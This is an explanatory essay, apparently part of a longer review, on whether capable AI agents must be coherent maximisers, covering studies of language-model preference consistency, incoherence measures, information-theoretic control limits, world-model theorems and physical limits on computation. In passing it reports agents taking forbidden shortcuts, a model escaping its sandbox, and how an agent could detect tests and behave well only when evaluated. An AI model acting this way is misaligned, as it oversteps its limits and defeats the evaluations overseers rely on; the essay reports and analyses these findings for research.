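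An outside observer could easily miss a gap. An agent that swaps the egg for the album and then refuses the poorer egg makes the same choices as one that likes the album more. To find the gap, the observer would have to repeat the offer many times, add a dollar to one side or the other, and see whether the pattern of choices changed.

Independence can be challenged in a similar way. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes agents with absolute duties, such as a duty not to kill, that no amount of other value can outweigh. These agents round very small expected violations down to zero so that they can still do ordinary things like drive to a shop. In Barrington's example, an agent aims a revolver at someone, knowing that exactly one of the revolver's 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in place, firing kills her, but not firing leaves many other people to die. If an empty chamber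 is in place, firing only frightens her.

The agent wouldn't pull the trigger if it knew the chamber was loaded, because of its duty, or if it knew the chamber was empty, because frightening her would achieve nothing. When it doesn't know, it may round the 1% risk of killing her down to zero, and the chance to save many lives then favours firing. This violates the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence. It also gives the agent a reason not to find out which chamber is in place, since it would then refuse to fire. Avoiding this information is strange, but it doesn't make a loss certain. Barrington argues that such agents wouldn't behave irrationally or come under pressure from their surroundings to become maximisers.

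### What consistency costs

Even where inconsistency does lead to losses, an agent may do better to accept them. Bales (2023) argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that behaving like an expected-utility maximiser can be expensive and bring only limited benefits. If an agent falls into the three-cent circle once in every 1,000 decisions, for example, it loses an average of 0.003 cents per decision. If checking each decision for consistency costs 0.01 cents in computing, the agent saves money by not checking.

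An exploiter who noticed the agent's circular preferences would keep trading with it, and its losses would grow. The agent could prevent this without putting all its preferences in order, for example by refusing to deal with anyone who had already left it poorer and no better off. Its preferences would still be circular, so an observer who saw no losses and inferred that the agent had a utility function would be wrong.

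Full consistency may also be impractical. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no practical amount of computing is enough to find choices that satisfy the axioms. Agents with such utility functions can only maximise approximately, which can break the axioms. If they insisted on obeying the axioms, their choices might be far from the best by their original standards, so an agent that cared about results could reasonably prefer to be slightly inconsistent.

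### Pressure from markets and training

Defenders of the coherence argument can concede that consistency isn't inevitable and still say that agents are under pressure to become consistent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that some kinds of behaviour can come under pressure even if every kind is compatible with coherence. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts that a coherent agent could do anything, but allows for some pressure towards coherence. However, nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and the same is true of Clark's incentive to resist shutdown.

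Levine suggests that competition may, over time, favour agents that look as if they are maximising something, because agents that pay to trade in circles will end up poorer. This effect is weakened because competition also limits how much others can exploit these agents. A trader who charges a cent for a swap that costs nothing to arrange will soon face rivals who charge less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Laibson and Yariv on how competitive markets protect people whose preferences don't fit expected utility, and work by von Widekind showing that such preferences can survive evolution.

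Training is a more direct source of coherence. When the reward in reinforcement learning depends on results, going round in circles usually lowers it. With a discount rate of 0.9, three wasted steps before a reward reduce its value by about 27%. This is a good but partial answer to the triviality objection. An agent could value the circle for its own sake, but training would tend to remove that preference whenever it lowered the reward. A numerical reward can also close gaps in an agent's preferences, since it makes any two results comparable.

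But training removes only the inconsistencies that lower the agent's reward during training. It may leave circular preferences among options the agent never encountered, and developers can deliberately choose rewards that create gaps in the agent's preferences. The agent's goal may also differ from its training reward, as it did in CoinRun. The argument from training therefore depends on the particular training process, and the agent's capability alone doesn't support it.

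### What would make it a prediction

For the argument to predict what a particular agent will do, several further things have to be true:

- The agent's utility depends on a short list of things that the observer has named in advance, such as the money it has left and whether its task is finished.
- The agent can rank every pair of options that it is likely to face.
- Its preferences stay the same long enough for choices at different times to count as choices between the same things.
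- Inconsistency costs it more than consistency would.
- Training, competition or the agent itself corrects the inconsistencies, and the corrections carry over to new situations.

Even these assumptions wouldn't imply that the agent seeks power, because an agent that ranks being shut down above everything else can satisfy all four axioms. Forecasting power-seeking also requires an assumption about which goals the agent has.

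Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose one such restriction, asking whether a policy looks nearly optimal for a sparse reward function, which gives rewards in only a few places. Shah's U fails this test because it gives a reward at every step. In one experiment, they generated 10,000 small worlds, each with ten states and four actions, and trained a classifier to tell optimal policies from random ones. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed stayed put less and reached states with more ways out, as one would expect from Turner and colleagues' theory of power-seeking. These worlds were deterministic and the agent could always stay where it was, so the result is only a small step towards a test for real agents.

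Consistency is easier to test. An agent that meets the conditions above and chooses A over B and B over C should also choose A over C. Researchers can offer it all three pairs, varying the wording and order of the options, and count how often its choices form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

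## Whether larger models are more consistent

The coherence argument predicts that capable systems tend to get rid of inconsistencies, so more capable models should choose and act more consistently. Some researchers have tested this by asking a model for many pairwise choices and checking how well a single utility function fits them. Others give a model the same task many times and check whether it makes the same mistakes.

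### A utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 chat models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders. There were nearly 125,000 possible pairs, so they concentrated on those whose ranking was still unclear.

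They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 1/2 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers. If x's average utility is one unit higher than y's and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

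This formula predicted new choices more accurately for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Those models were also more decisive, and their choices formed fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Greater decisiveness could account for some of this drop. If a model has one clear ranking but departs from it at random in 10% of its choices, 9% of triples will form cycles, compared with about 1% if it departs in 1% of its choices.

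More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. But when Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

### Wording, order and indifference

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. They also reported that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when the answer options included indifference.

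Mazeika and colleagues had checked for some of these effects. In OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them, added typing errors or relabelled the options. But these utilities average over both orders of the options, so they can be stable even when many individual answers depend on the order.

For example, GPT-4o always picked option A when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was listed first. It took the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that always picking A is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. As further evidence, they noted that averaging over both orders greatly improved the fit. However, averaging would also help if the order effect were a bias unrelated to indifference.

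The car example is better evidence that the model has some real preferences, but it doesn't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Telling them apart would take a much smaller change in the amount, such as an extra dollar. Forcing a choice and averaging the answers makes a gap look like indifference, so this method can't show that a model's preferences are complete.

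Other critics questioned what the choices measured. The prompt has the model choose which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, so a choice between saving lives in two countries may partly reflect what the news implies about conditions there. A model could answer such questions consistently without valuing the lives differently.

### One ranking or several

A few cycles could be noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this explanation on seven open-weight models. The models compared every pair within four lists of 50 items: jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, US cities and isotopes. If the noise is the same for every item, a model that favours A over B and B over C should favour A over C at least as strongly as it favours A over B or B over C. The models broke this rule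 more than noise could explain in nearly every case, and they still showed significant inconsistency when the wording and order stayed fixed.

In one cycle, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Mazeika and colleagues' formula is more flexible than the rule because it gives each outcome its own variance. But it can't produce this cycle either, because the outcome with the higher average utility always has more than a 50% chance of being preferred.

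Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may instead switch between several rankings, each of them consistent. Suppose it uses these three equally often:

- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

A model can choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The same thing can happen when voters whose individual preferences are consistent choose between candidates by majority.

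A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking, but the number of rankings required did not always fall as models got larger. Describing the choices of Google's Gemma 3 12B took about two rankings for the car dilemmas and one for the jokes. The larger and newer Gemma 4 31B took one for the dilemmas and about three for the jokes. The extra rankings don't necessarily reflect competing values, since Qwen 2.5 14B took about three for the populations of cities, which are a matter of fact.

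*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found that six models gave inconsistent estimates of what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, based on a description of that person's preferences. If the person would pay $300 for one room and $250 for another, a price difference of $50 should make the two equally attractive. When asked for that difference directly, the models often gave answers that didn't match their estimates for the individual options, and averaging repeated answers didn't remove the discrepancy. The models were judging another person's preferences, not their own, but the results show that a utility function fitted to one kind of question may fail on another.

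### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. To test this, he asked scientists he knew to rank 60 AI models, organisms, people and institutions. Five judges ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, which included how well their behaviour could be explained as pursuing a single fixed utility function. The judges didn't know the hypothesis. Within each category, entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

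Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and said its main weakness was that the judges disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have mistaken plans they couldn't follow for a lack of plans. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but people understand fewer of the crow's actions. He added that a less coherent agent could still be more effective. If its capabilities grew tenfold while the share it used coherently halved, it would be five times as effective.

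Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these judgements with measurements. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. They define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and close to 1 if its mistakes follow almost no pattern.

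The measure for coding tasks is the easiest to work through. Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times, and a program runs the same two tests on its code each time. If the agent passes a test with frequency p, the error for that test is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The table shows each quantity averaged over the two tests for three imaginary agents.

| Agent | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
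|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| C | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Agents A and B fail equally often, but A always fails the same test. Agent C fails a fifth as often as B but has a higher incoherence. With a single test, incoherence equals the pass rate, so an agent can become more "incoherent" just by passing more often.

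### Length, difficulty and size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025. Their clearest result was that incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Claude Sonnet 4's answers to one question about being disconnected switched between two options in almost every sample, though the researchers picked this example for its unusually high variance.

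Longer tasks are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but about equally successful. Better performance therefore can't explain why the shorter attempts were more coherent, although it could explain the difference between agents B and C. But the comparison doesn't show that length causes incoherence, because a model may reason for longer when an attempt is already going badly.

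Whether larger models were more consistent depended on how hard the questions were. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. Their incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. The result on the hardest questions was similar for Google's Gemma 3 but not for Meta's Llama 3 on MMLU. Part of any rise may come from improvement, since a model that always got a hard question wrong becomes less consistent when it starts to get it right some of the time.

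In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, their systematic error (bias) fell faster than their inconsistency (variance).

Averaging a model's answers can reduce variance without making the model larger. Averaging E answers from o4-mini cut the variance to roughly 1/E of its original value and left the bias unchanged. This works for exam questions, but an agent that has already deleted a file can't average that action with others. Allowing more reasoning also slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

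### What incoherence leaves out

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail in inconsistent ways that don't correspond to any stable goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted online, objects that in most of the experiments consistency stayed the same or rose with model size. It also objects to the word "incoherence", because a model with very little variance and even less bias would count as highly incoherent despite hardly ever making a mistake. A broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. A consistent mistake may also come from a lack of ability, as in the smallest networks, rather than a wrong goal.

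A reply on the researchers' behalf accepted some of these points and suggested the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency". In the revised paper, the researchers use "error-incoherence". They also acknowledge that their tasks had clear right answers and, as far as they could tell, no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. Where there is such a mismatch, they expect bias to dominate as models improve.

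One commenter found the whole hypothesis implausible because AI companies are working to make agents stay on track for longer. But agents can stay on track for longer even as a larger share of their error comes from variance. An agent that makes one fatal slip every 1,000 steps on average completes a 1,000-step task about 37% of the time. At one slip every 10,000 steps, it succeeds about 90% of the time, even if all its remaining slips are random. For someone relying on the agent, the fall in total error matters more than the share due to variance.

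### Why the two measures can disagree

Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy score depends only on which of two outcomes a model chooses more often, whereas the bias–variance method counts how much the model's answers vary between attempts. A model that followed a single ranking in just 60% of its choices could therefore get a perfect accuracy score, even though its answers varied greatly.

A ranking of outcomes may also have little effect on how a model works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven recent models' choices about countries, religions, animal species and policies. These utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. Size made little difference here, with accuracy of 93.6% for the small Qwen3.5 9B and 93.4% for the far larger DeepSeek V3.2.

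The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcome. Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the models to do well, the win rate was 76.8%. Models also wrote worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful, so they didn't entirely ignore the consequences.

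The rankings may still be meaningful. A conscientious translator may prefer one charity to another and still work equally hard for both, and the models may not have believed the sponsor was real. Zhou and Ackerman cite other work from 2026 in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused. A fitted utility function may therefore help forecast what a model will choose or recommend, but not how hard it will work for a result.

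Neither method measures whether an agent pursues one aim steadily within a single long run. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 17% of identical runs, roughly the overall rate for the two Gemini models in the office experiments. If the shortcut counts as the error, the agent's incoherence is 83%. Yet in each run where it took the shortcut, the agent may have worked methodically to finish its task by forbidden means. High incoherence across runs is therefore weak evidence that individual failures are aimless. Researchers would need to examine the sequence of actions within each run and check whether the agent returns to the same aim after an interruption or setback.

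## How much information an agent needs to control its surroundings

An agent can't respond to something it knows nothing about, no matter how consistent it is. Someone calling a fair coin toss will be wrong half the time, whatever they want and however well they reason. This is a resource bound, a limit on what any agent can do with a given amount of energy, time, computation or information.

### Measuring uncertainty with a coin

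Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a system X is in state x with probability p(x), its entropy is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and three fair coins have 3 bits. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right.

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is the average fall in the entropy of X when an observer learns C:

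I(X; C) = H(X) − H(X|C)

Suppose a friend sees the result of a fair coin toss and reports it. If the friend is always right, the report supplies 1 bit. If the friend is wrong 10% of the time, the listener is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the report supplies 0.53 bits. If the friend is right half the time, the report supplies no information. A friend who is always wrong supplies a full bit, because the listener can reverse every report.

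### Having enough responses

In the 1950s, the British psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby found a limit on how steady a regulator can keep an outcome against disturbances. Calculating this limit, called the law of requisite variety, requires only counting the possible disturbances and the regulator's responses. With D disturbances and R responses, there will be at least D/R different outcomes. A regulator that can tolerate T outcomes therefore needs at least D/T responses.

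Suppose a disturbance turns a dial by 0 to 11 steps out of 12, and a regulator can turn it back by 0, 3, 6 or 9 steps. The regulator can limit the dial to three final positions (12/4), but no fewer, because it must use at least one of its four responses for three or more disturbances, and those disturbances leave the dial in different positions. To return the dial to zero every time, it would need all 12 responses. Four responses can remove at most 2 bits of uncertainty.

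The law applies only when the same response to two different disturbances produces two different outcomes. Thick insulation breaks this condition because it keeps a room's temperature steady through many kinds of weather without responding to any of them. The law also leaves out how the regulator detects which disturbance has occurred.

### What sensors can add

In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a bound that covers both insulation and sensors. Let X be the state of a system before a controller acts, C the controller's action and X′ the state afterwards. The controller removes H(X) − H(X′) bits of uncertainty. A blind controller chooses its action without any information about X. If B is the most that any blind controller could remove, from any starting probabilities, then every controller obeys:

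H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; C)

Sensors can therefore add at most one bit of control beyond B for each bit of information they supply.

A later proof, in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, treats a controller with sensors as a collection of blind ones. Consider only the occasions when the controller chose a particular action c. Its sensors affected which starting states belong to this group, but within the group it does exactly what a blind controller would do if it always chose c. It therefore removes at most B bits there. Averaging over all the actions gives:

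H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ B

On average, knowing the action doesn't increase uncertainty about the final state, so H(X′) is at least H(X′|C), and therefore at least H(X|C) − B. The reduction in entropy, H(X) − H(X′), is then at most B + H(X) − H(X|C), which is B plus the mutual information between X and C.

A one-bit thermostat illustrates the bound. Suppose a room is equally likely to be cold or warm, and the thermostat can either leave it alone or run a machine that makes a cold room warm and a warm room cold. Without a sensor, the thermostat can't remove any uncertainty, so B is 0. With a perfect sensor, it runs the machine only when the room is cold, so the room always ends up warm and the thermostat has removed 1 bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is right 90% of the time, the room ends up warm 90% of the time. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the thermostat has removed 0.53 bits, which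 equals the information the sensor supplied.

The thermostat wouldn't need a sensor if its heater made any room warm and never overheated it. B would then be 1 bit, since a blind controller could leave the heater on. Chaotic systems, in which small errors grow, are at the other extreme. If the uncertainty about a system's position doubles at every step, a blind controller loses 1 bit per step, and a controller needs at least 1 bit of new information per step to keep the uncertainty from growing.

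*Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, warns that the definition of B is easy to misread. For example, a machine might clear 1,000 bits of disorder if someone enters the right four-digit code. A random code has an entropy of 13.3 bits. A blind controller with one guess removes 0.1 bits on average, while a controller that knows the code removes all 1,000. The 13.3 bits of information therefore let the controller remove almost 1,000 more bits of disorder. The bound still holds because B covers every starting situation, including one where the code is always 0000 and a blind controller always enters 0000, so B is 1,000. The bound is true here but useless for estimating how much knowing the code helps, which matters for AI agents because they often work with passwords.

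An observer can also use the bound to infer the minimum information a controller must have had. In an example from the same guide, a controller sees the first four digits of a random five-digit binary string and guesses that the fifth is 1. A correct guess resets the string to 00000, and a wrong guess leaves it unchanged. B is 1 bit, and the controller removes 2.17 bits of entropy, so it must have had at least 1.17 bits of information, though it actually had 4. If the observer uses only strings that end in 1, the controller removes 4 bits and the inferred minimum rises to 3.

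Entropy is also a crude measure of success. A room equally likely to be at 5°C or 45°C has the same 1 bit of uncertainty as one equally likely to be at 20°C or 21°C. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg broadened the analysis to general convex cost functions, which can penalise large errors more heavily.

### Must a good regulator contain a model?

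Having information about a system's present state is different from having a model of how the system works. In 1970, Ashby and Roger Conant published a theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator adds avoidable uncertainty if it responds to the same state in different ways that lead to different outcomes. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has one fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby counted this mapping from states to responses as a model.

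The good regulator theorem proves less than its title claims. It covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", so it isn't true of every good regulator (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025, *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*). The mapping from the system's states to the regulator's responses can also be trivial. A heater that is always on responds the same way to every state of the room, so it would count as a model of the room. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* adds that theorems of this kind describe only a regulator's output, not its internal structure.

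One way to repair the theorem is to add an information bottleneck, as *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2021) does. If a regulator must store what it has seen in limited memory before it learns which task it will face, its best summary has to keep whatever information about the system's state could matter for whichever task comes.

Virgo and colleagues define a model differently. They prove that whenever an agent in their setting keeps itself or its surroundings within a chosen set of good states, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment that the agent updates in response to its sensors. These beliefs can be as uninformative as "the temperature is somewhere in the safe range", and they depend on the observer's choices, much as they do in Dennett's intentional stance. The theorem therefore doesn't predict how much any agent knows.

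### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the stronger result that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must encode a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices alone. The model is an estimate of P(s′|s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

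For example, suppose an observer wants to know how likely a button is to open a door. The observer gives the agent the goal of pressing the button ten times and having the door open either at most k times or more than k times. The agent must commit to one of these two outcomes with its first action, before it presses the button.

If the true probability is 70%, the chance of more than six openings in ten presses is 65% and the chance of more than seven is 38%. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than k" when k is 6 and on "at most k" when k is 7. The observer sees the agent change its bet and infers that about seven presses in ten succeed. A longer series of presses gives a more precise estimate.

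The theorem assumes that:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent sees the complete state, has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random.
- For every goal with up to n sub-goals in sequence, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

The number n is the goal depth, and δ limits the agent's regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For a true probability P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most:

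√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives this limit for a transition with a probability of 50%.

| Agent's success, compared with the best possible | Depth 51 | Depth 501 | Depth 5,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (δ = 0) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| At least half (δ = 0.5) | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| At least a tenth (δ = 0.9) | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Longer goals can make up for low competence, so even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model of its surroundings if it achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate on very long goals. Agents that optimize only for the next step need no such model. To open a door with one press, an agent only has to know which button is most likely to work, and that doesn't reveal how likely it is to work.

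The theorem also guarantees little about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 1 in 1,000, a perfect agent at depth 501 could still have an error of 0.002, twice the true value, so it could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. This is a serious gap for safety because many of the outcomes people most want an agent to foresee are rare.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the main assumption. The average error in the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which the agent's average regret was at most 4%. This suggests that the result doesn't require an agent to be competent at every goal, though a real agent can face far more situations than these 20 states.

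### Relaxing the assumptions

Several papers from 2026 replace the least realistic assumptions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent's average regret is low, and allows it to choose at random. Suppose an agent must bet on one of two plans, one with an 80% chance of success and the other with a 20% chance. If it picks the worse plan a fraction w of the time, its regret is 0.75w, so a regret of 0.075 means it picks the worse plan 10% of the time. Low regret therefore limits how often the agent can pick the worse plan when one is clearly better.

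*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows random choices if δ is below 1/2. Above that, an agent could choose between the two plans by coin toss every time and reveal nothing. The paper also shows that simpler goals are enough to recover a non-random agent's model, with an error that shrinks roughly as log n / n, faster than in the original theorem.

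Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds for agents that see only part of their environment, even if every state looks the same to them, but only because the goals refer to the true states. Such an agent can wander at random until it has pressed the button often enough, and it needs knowledge only for its first bet. It may reach the goal without noticing. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent that always observes the same thing can be optimal without knowing anything about the world. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

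Nayebi approaches hidden states through memory. Two hidden worlds can produce the same behaviour on every goal up to a given depth, so success can't always show which one the agent is in. But success does require a memory that separates histories when they call for clearly different bets, so an agent is only forced to represent the distinctions its tasks test. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also looks for the model in memory, because its agent isn't told which task or environment it faces and has to infer this from experience.

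*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent in a world much larger than itself generally cannot be universally competent, and that to succeed at particular goals it needs an accurate model of only the transitions that matter for them. An agent could therefore predict the behaviour of a code repository very well and the reactions of its users badly.

Coping with changes to the environment requires knowledge of causes as well. A thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater will cool a cold room further. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that are told what has changed and keep succeeding after many changes of this kind. An observer who knows such an agent's utility function can use the agent's choices to recover an approximate causal model of whatever affects that utility.

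### What these results rule out

The world-model theorems show that any agent that succeeds at a wide range of long tasks in a domain must encode how that domain responds to its actions. A forecaster can therefore infer some of what an agent knows from what it can do, but not how the agent represents this knowledge or whether it uses it to plan.

None of these results predicts which outcome an agent will aim for. With its wiring reversed, the thermostat would make every room cold and still remove 1 bit of uncertainty. An accurate world model is useful for almost any goal. Richens and colleagues can recover the model because they know which goals they gave the agent. Without that knowledge, they couldn't separate the agent's beliefs from its goals, as with the man and his umbrella.

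The Touchette–Lloyd bound restricts an agent in practice only if someone can count all the information that reaches it. Such a count is possible for a well-kept secret. An agent with no information about a random 128-bit key has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing it on its first try, however intelligent it is. But an agent with a web browser has far more information than most tasks require. Even at 5 bits per word, a 500-word page supplies 2,500 bits, while picking out one target among a million takes about 20 bits. Information can also come from training data, saved notes or other agents. An agent that escapes its sandbox, as OpenAI's long-running model sometimes did, also gains channels that nobody included in the count.

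Evaluators may find the bound more useful in reverse, to infer what information an agent has from what it does. If an agent in a sealed test correctly names a random 20-bit number, evaluators can conclude that the number has leaked, even if they can't find the leak. An agent that behaves well in every test and badly in every real task must have information about which situation it is in. If the two are equally common, it needs exactly 1 bit. Evaluators could prevent this by making tests indistinguishable from real use, but one unrealistic file name may supply that bit.

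## Limits set by energy, computation and hardware

An agent can have all the information it needs and still lack the means to use it. A chess position, for example, contains everything that determines the best move, but no computer could follow every line of play to its end. Some limits on computing come from physics and hold for every machine. Others depend on the methods people have found so far, or on the chips and electricity they can buy, and these limits can change within months.

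### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated that a computer must release at least kT ln 2 of heat when it erases one bit of information, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 27°C, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains why erasing a bit can produce heat. The laws of motion never turn two different states of the world into the same state. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, so the information about its earlier value must survive elsewhere. If that information goes into another bit, the computer has only moved it. Otherwise it goes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

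The limit applies only to steps that lose information. A computer can undo a NOT, which flips a bit, but not an AND, which gives 0 for three different pairs of inputs. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that a computer could perform any computation using only steps it can undo, so in principle computing requires no minimum amount of energy. In practice, machines make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits. The philosopher Norton disputes the link between losing information and using energy, arguing that ideas about information add nothing to thermodynamics.

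Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on eight-bit numbers, or roughly 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* puts the minimum for multiplying two such numbers below 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, the energy needed to erase all 16 input bits. The chip uses about ten million times as much, so its efficiency could double about 23 times before it reached the limit.

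Lloyd also derived that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ logical operations a second, where ħ is a constant from quantum mechanics. Spreading the work over more parts doesn't raise the total. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass, it could perform up to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. It could store about 2.1 × 10³¹ bits in a volume of one litre.

Such a computer would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in every ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. An H100, which weighs about a kilogram with its circuit board, is about 22 orders of magnitude slower, even if each of its operations counts as a thousand of Lloyd's.

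### Superintelligence and perpetual motion

Lawrence (2025), in *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, compares the promise of superintelligence to an imaginary promise by the car makers of 1925 to build a car that needs no fuel, which the second law of thermodynamics rules out. Lawrence looks for an equivalent law for intelligence in Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so seems to lower a gas's entropy without doing work. On one account, the second law still holds because the demon's decisions require memory, and erasing that memory releases heat.

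Lawrence's own theory describes a system that exchanges no information with any observer. He assumes that the entropies of its separate variables have a constant sum, which gives the theory the kind of conserved quantity that is missing for AI agents. He concedes that the work is far from finished, and he gives no number for how intelligent a system could be. In a footnote, he narrows his target to a "superintelligence singularity". In a later lecture, *Information and Intelligence*, Lawrence (2026) posed the comparison as a question, though he still held that "impossibilities are much more robust than predictions".

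Physical limits are robust, and they rule out self-improvement that continues forever, but the limit on computation is too far away to be of much use in forecasting when improvement will stop. Physics rules out a car that runs without fuel, whereas a superintelligent system would only have to outdo people, whose brains run on about 20 watts. According to *Energetics of the brain and AI*, 20 watts is enough for roughly 10²² bit erasures a second at Landauer's limit. A 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million brains.

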